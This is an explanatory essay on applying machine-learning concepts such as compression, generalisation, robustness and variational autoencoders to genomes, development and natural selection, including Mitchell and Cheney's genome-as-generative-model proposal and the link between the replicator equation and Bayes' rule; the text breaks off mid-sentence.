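# Using machine-learning concepts to explain biological systems: where the comparison helps and where it misleads

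## What compression, generalisation and robustness mean in machine learning and in biology

Machine learning builds programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules by hand. Biologists have borrowed much of its vocabulary, describing genomes as compressed models, evolution as a form of learning, and cells and brains as networks that generalise to new conditions and withstand noise. Each of these terms has a definition in machine learning that can be checked by calculation or experiment, but in biology the same term may refer to a measurement, a hypothesis or a loose resemblance, and the wording alone does not show which. A small program that reads handwritten digits is enough to illustrate the machine-learning definitions.

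### A network that reads digits

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, made up of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a curve, as Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019) explain in *Neural network models and deep learning*, a primer for biologists. Without the curve, a stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum.

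*Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, explains how to build a small network. The input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. These feed a middle layer of 30 units, called the hidden layer, which feeds ten output units, one per digit. The answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest value. Even this small network has 23,820 weights and 40 biases. Together these are its parameters, and they start out random.

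Training needs a score to improve. The loss function is the number that a training procedure makes small, here half the average squared gap between the outputs and the right answers:

C = (1/2n) Σ ‖y(x) − a(x)‖²

The sum runs over the n training images x, a(x) is the list of ten outputs for an image, and y(x) is the correct list (for a 6, a one in the place for 6 and zeros elsewhere). For every weight, the program works out how fast C would change if that weight rose a little. It then uses gradient descent, moving the weight a small step in the direction that lowers C: new w = w − η ∂C/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all the rates of change in one backward pass through the network, and the program repeats the update on batches of ten images.

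A learning rule is any such procedure for changing the parameters based on performance. Kriegeskorte and Golan mention a cruder one that changes the weights at random and keeps the changes that help. They call this the evolutionary approach and point out that with millions of weights, it usually takes too long to find a change that improves performance.

The images come from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, each labelled with the correct digit. Its 60,000 training images came from 250 people and its 10,000 test images from 250 other people. The textbook's network trains on 50,000 of the training images, and the other 10,000 form a validation set, meant for choosing settings such as the step size. After 30 passes through the 50,000 images, the network classifies about 95% of the test digits correctly.

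### Representation and compression

A representation is an internal state that stands for something else and that a later part of the system uses that way. In the digit network, the 30 hidden values are the obvious candidate, since the output layer receives nothing else. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and usability* that philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists set different requirements for calling something a representation. In the loosest usage, any state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Researchers who use the word more strictly also ask whether the information is relevant to the system's goals, whether its format lets later parts process it, and whether they do. The signals leaving the eye, for example, contain an object's identity, but in a format too tangled for a simple readout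 to extract it.

*Representation biases* (2025) sets out neuroscientists' working test for the strict sense. They check that they can decode the expected content from a pattern of activity, and that intervening on the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. For the digit network, this would mean predicting the digit from the hidden values, then altering those values and checking that the answer changes to match. The alignment score, which measures how well a network's internal activity predicts or resembles recorded brain activity, is weaker evidence because it involves no intervention.

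Compression means describing something in fewer bits, either exactly or with some loss. An image of 784 pixels with 256 grey levels takes 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits. Naming one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The classifier therefore compresses the image severely and with heavy loss, since the handwriting can't be redrawn from the digit's name. A related measure, mutual information, is the number of bits of information one variable gives about another. If all ten digits are equally common, a hidden state that determines the digit has about 3.3 bits of mutual information with it, and one that narrows it to two equally likely digits has about 2.3.

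The meaning of compression depends on what the bits describe. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compression of a system's states, as when 784 pixels become 30 hidden values, from compression of its parameters, where behaviour depends on only a few combinations of many underlying numbers. The brain shows the second kind, since differently wired circuits with constantly changing connections can produce the same function. People also describe a trained model as a compression of its training data, but this description fits the digit network poorly. At 32 bits per parameter, the network takes up about 760,000 bits. The 50,000 training images take up over 300 million bits, but the network cannot reproduce them. It can mostly reproduce the 50,000 correct answers it was trained to fit, but these need only about 166,000 bits, fewer than the network itself takes up at that precision.

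Some networks are trained only to compress. An autoencoder passes its input through a narrow middle layer, then reconstructs the input from the values in that layer, with the reconstruction error as its loss. If it is trained on handwritten digits, some of those values might track the slant or thickness of the stroke. They serve as latent variables, unobserved quantities from which a model generates what we observe. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to this middle layer.

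### Generalisation and overfitting

Generalisation is good performance on cases that played no part in shaping the system. The 95% accuracy on test digits measures it, and the test is fair because the digits come from new writers. Memorising the habits of the 250 people who wrote the training digits would not help with 250 others. The textbook's exact figure, 95.42%, slightly overstates performance because it is the highest of 30 test-set scores from the best of three runs. *Deep Learning with Python*, another textbook, calls this problem an information leak. Whenever someone picks a setting by its score on held-out data, a little information about those data gets into the model.

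Overfitting means fitting accidental features of past cases in a way that makes a model worse on new ones. *Deep Learning with Python* shows this with two experiments on the same images of digits. The first compares adding 784 values of random noise to each image with adding 784 zeros. Both versions contain the same information about the digit, but accuracy on held-out digits is about one percentage point lower with the noise, because the network learns chance correlations between the noise and the labels. The second experiment shuffles the labels so they have no relation to the images. The training loss still falls, but accuracy on new digits stays at 10%.

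Blind guessing among ten digits would also achieve that 10%. Guessing is the simplest example of a null model, a simpler account that leaves out the claimed mechanism but might produce the same observation. Without a test on new digits, a low training loss would look like learning. The network in this experiment has about 407,000 parameters for 48,000 training images. A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the data exactly. Such networks often still generalise well, and as their size grows, the error on new cases can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent.

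A theorem from the 1980s ties compression to generalisation, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) treats it as one of the most basic links between the two. Suppose that a rule takes b bits to write down, in a code fixed beforehand, and agrees with all m examples drawn independently from some source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on further examples from that source is at most

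(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

A rule of 1,000 bits that fits 50,000 examples will, with 99% confidence, err on fewer than 1.4% of new ones. For the digit network's 760,000 bits, the formula gives an upper bound on the error rate above 10, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. This would be true even if the network had fitted every training image, yet it classifies 95% of new digits correctly. So a short description is enough for generalisation, but a system can generalise without an obviously short one. The theorem also holds only when the new cases come from the same source as the old, which is a mild assumption for digits but a strong one for organisms whose surroundings change.

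### Robustness

Robustness is the ability to keep a function despite a disturbance, such as a change to the inputs, parts or genes. The definition has to name the disturbance, because a system can withstand one and fail under another. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) corrupted the MNIST test images of handwritten digits in fifteen ways and tested several networks on them. One simple network scored 99.22% on clean images and 98.26% on images with shot noise, a kind of random speckle, but 56.33% when the digits were shifted within the frame. Training against one disturbance did not protect against another either. A network trained to resist deliberately misleading pixel changes scored 10.36% on brightened images, about the level of guessing.

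Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to robustness. In *RECAP*, Zhang (2026) trained five networks on clean digits only and tested them on a similar set of corruptions. ResNet-18, a standard image network, had the lowest error on clean digits, 0.9%, but its error rose under corruption about as much as that of AlexNet, an older reference network. Zhang's own brain-inspired design had a clean error of 11.7%, and its error rose about a third as much. The score measures the increase over each network's own clean error, so a network that starts out worse can look more robust while still making many mistakes. Anyone who claims that a system is robust, living or not, should report both its performance before the disturbance and how much it loses.

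### From genes to bodies and populations

An organism's genotype is its inherited DNA sequence, and its phenotype is its body and behaviour. Development is the process that leads from genotype to phenotype, starting with the fertilised egg. Genes are stretches of DNA that cells copy and, in most of the cases that matter here, translate into proteins. Some of these proteins bind to DNA near other genes and raise or lower their activity. A gene regulatory network is a set of genes that affect one another's activity in this way through their products.

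Modellers often represent gene regulation as a weighted network. The activity of gene i at the next moment is f(Σ wᵢⱼ sⱼ), where sⱼ is the present activity of gene j, wᵢⱼ is the strength and direction of its influence on gene i, and f is a curve like the one in the digit network. The formula is nearly that of a hidden layer, except that the outputs loop back as inputs. The weights are physically very different, though. A computer stores each weight as one number that the training program can change directly, whereas in a cell, as Mitchell and Cheney describe it, the influence depends on the affinity between a protein and a binding site, which separate pieces of DNA encode.

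Mutation is a change in the DNA sequence. Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a genotype in a given environment, and selection is the systematic spread of fitter genotypes. Random drift is the change in a population's make-up caused by chance in who reproduces. Suppose two genotypes each make up half of a population, and one has an expected 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 of the other. Selection raises the fitter genotype's expected share in the next generation from 50% to about 52.4%. If that generation has only ten individuals, chance typically moves the share by around 16 percentage points, far more than selection does. With a million individuals, chance moves it by about 0.05 points.

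In the preprint of *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, Frank (2024) argues that bacteria tend to live in large populations, where selection can prune superfluous wiring from regulatory networks, whereas multicellular organisms tend to live in smaller ones, so their networks may keep connections that serve no purpose. Gradient descent is also partly random because it uses small batches of images, but accident may shape an organism's wiring far more than it shapes a trained network's weights. Evolvability, which has no fixed counterpart in the digit network, is the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation. For example, a single mutation can lengthen the bones on both sides of the body together, leaving an animal that can still walk.

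### The same words applied to living things

The published version of the same article (Frank, 2025) gives a clear example of representation. A cell may encode the recent availability of several nutrients in the levels of a few internal chemicals, then decode those levels into a suitable metabolic response. This is representation in the strict sense as well as the loose one, because a later step uses the internal state.

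Compression comes up most often in discussions of the genome. *The complete sequence of a human genome*, from the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, gives a length of 3.055 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, so one copy of the genome takes about 6 billion bits. *The human cell count and size distribution* (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a reference man has about 7 trillion cells with a nucleus, and sorts human cells into some 400 types. A plain list of the type of each nucleated cell would take about 60 trillion bits, ten thousand times the size of the genome, without recording where any cell is. A more efficient list would be much shorter, because neighbouring cells tend to be alike. Still, Mitchell and Cheney conclude that the genome cannot specify the number, position and type of every cell, and that the processes of development must supply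 much of the detail. Whether the genome is a compressed description of the body depends on how much of the decompression one credits to the egg and to ordinary physics.

The term "generalisation" suits the immune system, which copes with pathogens that neither the person nor any ancestor has met. White blood cells called B and T cells carry receptors that the body assembles partly at random, before any infection, and the cells whose receptors happen to bind an invader multiply. The term fits well when infection with cowpox protects people against smallpox, because a past case has shaped the response to a related new one. It fits the response to an entirely unfamiliar pathogen less well, because that response relies largely on the variety of receptors, which no earlier infection produced.

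Overfitting would occur, for example, if selection over a run of mild springs adapted a plant lineage to flower early, and a late frost the next spring then severely damaged the plants. The mild springs correspond to the training set and the next spring to the test set. *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025) applies the term "overfitting" to evolutionary dynamics, and *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (2025) gives evolved sequences a generalisation score.

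The embryo is the standard example of robustness in biology. Regulatory molecules meet their binding sites by chance and some are present in small numbers, so two cells with the same DNA can make different amounts of the same protein. Embryos still mostly develop normally. Mitchell and Cheney note that even genetically identical animals raised in near-identical conditions vary in their details, so development is robust in the sense that its results stay within a viable range. They also point out that development has to buffer genetic variation as well as noisy chemistry. These are separate disturbances, so evidence that an embryo withstands one is not evidence that it withstands the other.

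### When a shared word brings a shared explanation

These examples use the words more or less correctly, but they don't yet explain anything. An embryo, a digit-recognition network and a thermostat can all withstand noise. A stronger claim is that the cause is also the same. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) hypothesises that overparameterisation may help make biological systems robust and easy to adapt, as it does for artificial networks. This hypothesis is testable, because if it is right, removing surplus connections from a regulatory network should make the network more fragile even when those connections do nothing under normal conditions.

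Opinions differ on how often such claims will succeed. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) takes the resemblance between evolved and engineered systems as evidence that few designs work for any system that must predict a changing world with limited resources. Frank asks how similar biological and machine-learning circuits are and answers, "Mostly, we do not know." He adds that no well-developed theory predicts where they must differ, so they can only be compared case by case. Each comparison has to establish whether the process that makes a term such as "compression" apply to the trained network also operates in the organism, or whether something else produces the same result.

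## Writing down which part of the organism stands for which part of the model

A comparison between an organism and a trained network is easier to check when written as a table, with one column for each. The philosopher Mary Hesse set out this method for scientific analogies in 1966. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates it with an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785: Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have moons, and Earth supports life, so Mars may too.

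Hesse sorted the rows of such a table into three kinds. Known similarities make up the positive analogy, and known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar system that may or may not have a counterpart in the other. The neutral rows often matter most for research, because each suggests something to look for in the organism.

### Filling in the table

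A machine-learning comparison needs at least six rows. For the digit network, the data are the labelled training images, the parameters are the weights and biases, and the loss function is the average squared error. The update rule is gradient descent, the output is a list of ten values, and the test set is the digits from other writers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fill in the machine-learning column for one named kind of network. "A neural network" in general has no particular data or loss function.
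2. Fill in the organism column with things a biologist could measure. "Information about the environment" is too loose for the data row, but "the spring temperatures that the last thousand generations met" would do.
3. Mark each row matched, mismatched or unknown.
4. Write down the conclusion to carry over from the network to the organism, and the rows it depends on.

People tend to skip the last step and count similarities instead, which proves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among line segments. Swans of one colour flock together, but that is no reason to expect lines of one length to do so. The philosopher Paul Bartha recommends first working out why the feature of interest arises in the familiar system, then listing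 what that explanation depends on, and only then looking for counterparts in the other system.

The argument that a lineage will cope with new environments because trained networks generalise depends on how well the data and test-set rows match the biology. The digit network did well on new digits partly because they came from the same kind of source as the old ones. A body looks nothing like ten output values, but that difference doesn't weaken the argument.

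### Stating how strong the claim is

The same table can accompany three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the network is a source of ideas. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Because points attract the fluid, he proposed testing whether they also attract lightning. He knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties to this one, but he didn't need one to choose an experiment.

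A stronger claim is that the same mathematics describes both systems. For example, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow times a constant. A calculation about one therefore also holds for the other, although water and electrons have little else in common. For a gene regulatory network, supporting this claim requires equations that fit measurements of real genes and predict new measurements.

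The strongest claim is that the same mechanism produces the result in both the organism and the model. Similar behaviour can't establish this, as Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, shows with an eighteenth-century example. The engineer Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that ate grain and later excreted, and it influenced physiologists' debates about digestion. After his death, an inspection showed that someone had loaded the tail with fake excrement before each performance, so what came out had no connection with the grain.

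Claims also tend to get stronger without new evidence. Nicholson, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes metaphors that guide research from those that explain and those that teach outsiders. He thinks biologists have seen that treating the parts of organisms as machines leads to good experiments, and have wrongly concluded that organisms are machines.

### How a variational autoencoder works

The geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney have proposed that the genome is a generative model of the organism. They compare it to a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder with a random step in its narrow middle layer.

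Take a network that trains on pictures of horses. The encoder passes the pixels of one picture, x, through layers with fewer and fewer units. It ends at the bottleneck, where it gives two numbers for each latent variable, a mean μ and a spread σ. The program then draws a random number ε from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, and sets the latent variable to z = μ + σε. The decoder takes these few values of z through wider and wider layers and produces a full picture, x̂. In a simple version, the loss for that picture is

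loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where the sum runs over the latent variables and, in practice, a factor sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty on the information that the latent variables carry about the picture. If μ = 0 and σ = 1 whatever the picture, z is pure noise and the penalty is zero. If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.82, or about 1.2 bits. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the decoder together, so the network keeps only information that improves the reconstruction by more than it costs.

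The random step also makes z slightly different each time the same picture goes through, so the decoder has to produce a sensible horse from a whole neighbourhood of values. After training, one can discard the encoder, draw z at random and decode it into a horse that appeared in no training picture, which is why people call the network a generative model.

Geneticists already use these networks as statistical tools. *Deep Generative Models for Discrete Genotype Simulation* (2025) adapts them to produce artificial genotypes, in which each site in the DNA has the value 0, 1 or 2. This work needs no table because, unlike Mitchell and Cheney's, it makes no claim about how organisms develop.

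### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney begin with older metaphors, including the blueprint. Stretches of DNA do not correspond to parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building. A blueprint also leaves out the construction steps, and it specifies details too tightly to account for differences between genetically identical animals.

In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr and, separately, the geneticists François Jacob and Jacques Monod compared the genome to a program. Development does run through ordered steps, but Mitchell and Cheney object that these steps are what needs explaining. The word "program" also suggests explicit instructions that run one after another, which biologists do not find in DNA. Mitchell and Cheney prefer "recipe", because a cook only sets up the conditions and leaves the rest to chemistry, so no two cakes come out the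 same. But they object that a recipe provides no mechanism and nothing to turn into equations.

In their own proposal, evolution is the encoder, the DNA is the bottleneck and the embryo is the decoder. The table below lists their correspondences, and they point out several of the mismatches themselves.

| Row | Variational autoencoder | Organism | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Pictures of horses | Past organisms and how they fared, without an exact definition | Unknown |
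| Encoder | Network that turns a picture into a code | Evolution over many generations | Mismatched |
| Bottleneck | A few latent variables | The DNA sequence | Matched in outline, format unknown |
| Parameters | Weights of the encoder and decoder | Affinities between regulatory molecules and their binding sites | Matched in outline |
| Random step | Drawing the latent variables | Chemical noise during development | Mismatched |
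| Decoder | Network whose weights training has fixed | Cells of the embryo | Mismatched |
| Loss function | Reconstruction error plus penalty | Differences in reproductive success | Mismatched |
| Update rule | Gradient descent | Mutation, recombination and selection | Mismatched in method, effect unknown |
| Output | A new picture of a horse | A new member of the species | Matched |
| Test set | Pictures left out of training | None proposed | Unknown |

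The DNA appears in two rows, which is a problem because a variational autoencoder keeps its parameters separate from its latent variables. The weights are the same for every horse, while the latent values differ from one horse to the next. Mitchell and Cheney call the DNA sequence the latent variables, then describe those variables as a network whose weights are the affinities. One could instead divide the sequence, so that the part all horses share supplies the weights and the variants that distinguish horses supply the latent values. That mapping would lead to different predictions about which mutations are harmful.

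### What the comparison returns

Mitchell and Cheney propose testing any analogy by asking whether it "gives you anything more than what you put into it". Their best candidate for passing this test concerns breeding. Breeders regularly change one trait without changing others, which is surprising because most traits depend on a great many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and most variants affect several traits.

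In some networks that draw faces, a user can change the age or add glasses and leave everything else alone. No single latent variable controls either feature, so the user adjusts a combination of them. Traits can depend on genes in a similar way. Suppose that trait A is g₁ + g₂ and trait B is g₁ − g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the contributions of two genes. Both genes affect both traits, but raising both contributions by 1 raises A by 2 and leaves B unchanged.

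This arithmetic holds wherever many causes add up, so a plain sum is a null model that explains the breeder's success without an autoencoder. The comparison with an autoencoder does suggest when separable combinations should arise. Mitchell and Cheney expect them where environmental conditions have varied independently in the past. That prediction could fail, for instance if populations that evolve under linked conditions have equally separable traits.

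In 1957 Conrad Waddington drew a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape, with valleys for the possible cell types and the genes as pegs and ropes that pull the ground into shape from below. Mitchell and Cheney also say that this picture may be "formally correct", because generative models create the same sort of landscape mathematically.

That claim of shared mathematics depends on a condition. In the simplest networks with such a landscape, the weights are symmetrical, meaning that unit i affects unit j as much as j affects i. If the units update one at a time, the network always moves downhill on the landscape until it settles. But gene A's effect on gene B need not equal B's effect on A, and networks without this symmetry can cycle instead of settling, as the genes of the daily body clock do. The landscape may still describe many decisions between cell types well, but researchers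 have to show this case by case.

Mitchell and Cheney's claims vary in strength. They deny that the genome is a type of variational autoencoder but say that the two share abstract principles. They also suggest that the idea may be the foundation of a theory, and that deep learning reflects the principles by which gene regulatory networks arise. The table supports using the comparison as a source of ideas and claiming shared mathematics for the network of affinities. There are too many mismatches in the encoder, decoder, loss function and update rule to support a claim of shared mechanism.

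### The weak rows

The most serious of these mismatches is the encoder's. The encoder of a variational autoencoder takes in a picture and produces a compressed code from it, but nothing in evolution takes in a body and produces a genome from it. An animal passes on a copy of the DNA it inherited, with a few mutations, and most of what happens to its body leaves no trace in the sequence. The DNA in the single cell that begins each generation is therefore a copy of earlier DNA and not a summary of the adult, although Mitchell and Cheney describe each generation as a compression to that cell.

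For the same reason, the reconstruction error has no counterpart. No step in evolution measures the distance between a parent's body and its offspring's. If an offspring differs from its parent and leaves more descendants, selection spreads the difference, whereas an autoencoder's training would reduce it.

It is also unclear what in biology would correspond to the training pictures. Mitchell and Cheney call the genome a historical record of the organism's form and its fit to the environment. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) instead describes evolution as a lossy compression of what an organism's ancestors experienced. Generalisation means producing new viable bodies if the data are bodies, but coping with new environments if the data are past environments. A lineage might do one well and the other badly.

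The decoder row fails in a different way. Training fixes an artificial decoder's weights, and the same weights then turn every code into a picture. An embryo, by contrast, keeps rebuilding its decoder as it grows. It begins with proteins and DNA packaging from the egg and sperm, and as its cells divide and specialise, changes in both alter which stretches of DNA are accessible and which proteins read them. This makes it even harder to call the genome a compressed description of the body, because the DNA also includes much of the information for building the decoder.

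An artificial decoder normally turns the same latent values into the same picture, so the variety comes from the random draw before decoding. In an organism, much of the variety comes from noise during development, which corresponds to decoding. Training with noisy latent values therefore resembles selection for tolerance of mutations more than selection for tolerance of noisy chemistry. A network trained with random disturbances inside its decoder would be a better model of the embryo's chemistry.

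Credit assignment means working out which of many parameters get the credit or blame for a result. Backpropagation does this for the digit network by calculating how the error changes with each parameter. An organism's reproductive success is a single result for its whole genome. Mitchell and Cheney list how evolution assigns credit as one of their open questions, and anyone who calls natural selection a learning rule has to answer that question.

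Their list also includes the "data format", meaning the physical things that count as latent variables. In the 2024 preprint, Mitchell and Cheney identified these, at the finest level of detail, with single DNA letters. In the published version, they add that the variables are relational, since a binding site matters only together with a protein that binds it, and that short sequence patterns might be the variables instead of single letters. Until someone settles this, nobody can count the latent variables or run the simplest experiment on an autoencoder, which is to change one latent variable and look at the output.

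### Other ways to fill in the table

Some rows improve with a different choice of network. Mitchell and Cheney say they picked the variational autoencoder to make the analogy concrete, and they name two alternatives. A generative adversarial network has a generator that produces pictures and a second network that classifies pictures as real or generated. The generator never receives a real picture and learns only from the second network's output, which is closer to natural selection. In a neural cellular automaton, every cell on a grid carries a copy of the same small network and updates its state from those of its neighbours. A picture can grow from a few cells, roughly as an embryo does.

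Ben Hartl, a physicist who works with the biologist Michael Levin, has evolved such automata. In the Thoughtforms Life podcast episode *Discussion w/ Kevin Mitchell, Nick Cheney, & Ben Hartl*, he reported that evolution can go faster when genes set the rules that cells follow than when they specify the final structure. The advantage depended on conditions, especially the amount of noise. This is evidence for Mitchell and Cheney's view that indirect encoding helps, from a system where the update rule really is mutation and selection.

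Hartl and Levin's *What does evolution make?* (2025), like Mitchell and Cheney's article, combines developmental genetics with machine learning. Levin's *Evolution and Intelligence* treats development as a problem-solving process that interprets prompts from the genome, so the cells would be the model and the DNA would be its input. This mapping and Mitchell and Cheney's lead to different predictions about where to intervene. If the cells hold the model, it should be possible to change an animal's form in lasting ways without editing its DNA.

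*The Stacked Autoencoder Evolution Hypothesis* (Iizuka, 2026) addresses the missing input to the encoder by proposing that self-replication is itself a form of encoding and decoding. In this scheme, a genetic molecule produces a shorter molecule, which may produce a shorter one still, and the chain then rebuilds the original. A mutation in one of the short molecules would change many features of the rebuilt molecule at once, which might explain sudden jumps in evolution.

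Iizuka illustrates the idea with a simulated chemistry of 15,000 molecules, a third each of lengths 13, 7 and 3. Every molecule is a string of numbers that also serves as the weights of a small network, so it can turn other molecules into new ones. At each step, the program draws 90% of the next population from the reaction products, copies 10% from the current population and adds small random changes. After roughly a hundred steps, the molecules begin to settle into two clusters, and the reconstruction error falls sharply.

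The fall in error is weak evidence of compression. Once only two states remain, a single bit is enough to identify one, and even the shortest molecules can store that. The error measure also compares each rebuilt molecule with its closest match anywhere in the original population, so a reaction that always swapped the two states would score almost perfectly while rebuilding no molecule correctly. Iizuka says that the simulation contains no pressure towards complexity and that the hypothesis lacks direct biological evidence. Cells copy DNA by pairing each letter with its complement, so the new strand is as long as the old one, and the shorter intermediate that the hypothesis needs has not been found.

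### Objections to the whole exercise

Developmental systems theory, which Mitchell and Cheney trace to Susan Oyama's *The Ontogeny of Information*, rejects the layout of the table. Along with its DNA, a new organism inherits an egg, an environment and, in some species, a culture. Variation in any of these can change how the organism develops, so the theory gives the genome no special status. Putting the genome alone in the row for the model assumes the special status that the theory disputes.

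Mitchell and Cheney reply that this view is too vague to build on. As a compromise, they suggest treating the genome and the fertilised egg together as the model, and the DNA as the compressed representation inside it. They add that the previous generation's DNA directed the making of the egg's proteins. In the Thoughtforms Life conversation, Mitchell argues that cats have kittens because they have cat DNA, even if genes do not do everything.

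That argument explains why a kitten is not a puppy, but not how much of the kitten's form is in the sequence, because a cat's egg also comes from a cat. The difficulty is plainer in some reptiles, where the temperature of the nest determines sex. Two eggs with identical DNA can hatch as a male and a female, so the sequence holds no information about which sex will emerge. For Mitchell and Cheney, the genome encodes both forms and the environment determines which one develops. A developmental systems theorist could instead count the temperature as part of the model. Both descriptions fit the same hatchlings, so no experiment on these eggs can distinguish between them, and anyone who measures information in the genome has to say which one they are using.

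*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) takes a position between the two. It says that the genome encodes the processes that cells carry out, not the organism itself. In the developing limb, only the forerunners of bone and skin are present at first, and the other tissues form around them in response to their signals. A mutation that reshapes the skeleton therefore doesn't need matching mutations in muscle and nerve. Mitchell and Cheney largely agree that the genome holds no direct information about the finished body, but the limb example shows that the word "decoder" has to cover a lot, including the signals between tissues.

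A common complaint is that biologists always describe life in terms of the latest technology. Nicholson lists the clock, the steam engine, the chemical factory and the computer as successive models of the organism. Mitchell expected this objection, and in the podcast he answers that an algorithm trains an autoencoder, but the trained network is a set of weights and contains no sequence of instructions. This distinguishes the new metaphor from "program", but only successful predictions could exempt it from the historical pattern. Cheney is less interested in the analogy itself than in a computational system that he can experiment on to learn about the biological one. His is the weakest of the three claims, and the complaint barely applies to it.

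Nicholson's main objection is that a machine serves the ends of whoever made or uses it, while an organism acts to keep itself in existence. An organism's parts produce and repair one another, and it can't be switched off and on again, whereas a digit network stored on a disk for a year is still the same network. The whole organism also shapes its parts. In experiments on newts in the 1940s, embryos with five sets of chromosomes had fewer and larger cells than normal. One to three of these cells were enough to form the wall of a kidney duct that normally takes three to five, and the duct came out the same size. An artificial decoder has no comparable way to compensate for a change in the size and number of its units.

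Levin and others reply that Nicholson's argument relies on an old idea of what a machine is. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) argue for updating the machine metaphor because cells achieve their flexible, cooperative behaviour through ordinary biochemical and electrical events. Nicholson's argument counts heavily against any claim that an organism is a kind of autoencoder, but much less against a claim that the two share mathematics, which doesn't require them to be the same kind of thing.

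A biologist who writes "fitness" in the loss-function row of the table can't assume that a lineage will improve as steadily as a network in training. An engineer chooses a loss function and usually holds it fixed while the network trains. If the function stays fixed and is smooth, a small enough step of gradient descent will lower it wherever its slope is not zero. Nobody chooses fitness, and it shifts as climates, predators and the population itself change.

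## Checking whether natural selection works like a learning rule

Several models of natural selection have the same equations as known learning procedures. Each match is exact under stated assumptions, so anyone who calls evolution a form of learning should name the procedure and check how closely a real population meets those assumptions.

### Selection and Bayes' rule

Suppose that a population contains several types of organism, which copy themselves without mutation or sex. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population and has fitness wᵢ, its share in the next generation is

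pᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ / w̄

where w̄ is the population's average fitness. Biologists call this the replicator equation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, has the same form. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, pointed this out independently.

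| Replicator equation | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Share of a type | Probability of a hypothesis before the evidence |
| Fitness of the type | Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood) |
| Average fitness | Overall probability of the evidence |
| Share in the next generation | Probability of the hypothesis after the evidence |

Suppose a type starts at 1% of the population and has a fitness of 1.1, while all the others have a fitness of 1.0. Its odds start at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies them by 1.1. Since 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97, the type reaches half the population in about 48 generations. Someone who gives a hypothesis a 1% chance, then makes 48 independent observations that are each 1.1 times as likely if it is true as if it is false, also ends up at about 50%.

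Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, concludes from this kind of equivalence that natural selection is a process of Bayesian inference. But the same equation also describes how money divides over time between two savings accounts with different interest rates, which involves no inference. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, notes that the replicator equation describes any proportional growth with shares that add up to one. Harper and Shalizi themselves treat Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation. Shalizi calls it an "extra simple case" because a likelihood does not depend on how much belief the other hypotheses have, whereas fitness can depend on how common the other types are.

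The identity is more informative when fitness is a probability. A desert plant might make seeds that each suit either a wet year or a dry year and die in the wrong one. A genotype that makes 70% of its seeds for wet years has a fitness proportional to 0.7 in a wet year and 0.3 in a dry one. A forecaster who gives wet years a 70% chance assigns the same likelihoods. Over seven wet years and three dry ones, this genotype leaves 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ / 0.5¹⁰, or about 2.3, times as many descendants as one that splits its seeds evenly. A genotype that makes only wet-year seeds dies out in the first dry year. In this example, the genotype is equivalent to a forecast, and selection weights it as Bayes' rule would. It is much harder to say what forecast a trait like thicker fur corresponds to.

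### Mutation and chance

Selection alone adds nothing new. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, just as a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero can never gain support. New types come from mutation, and if a fraction Qⱼₖ of type j's offspring are of type k, the equation becomes

pₖ′ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼQⱼₖ / w̄

Once mutation is added, selection no longer matches Bayes' rule. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) relates the combined process to a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool for tracking something that may change between observations. After each observation, the tool also estimates how its target may have changed, and mutation corresponds to this extra step. Good tracking requires these estimates to match how the target actually changes, but mutation rates reflect errors in copying DNA and need not match the speed at which the best genotype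 changes.

Iacovacci prefers to describe evolution as a series of experiments. A parent and its mutant offspring share nearly all their DNA and their surroundings, so the parent serves as the control and the mutant as the treated case. The difference in their fitness is the causal effect of the mutation. For organisms that reproduce without sex in a constant environment, the change in average fitness per generation is then

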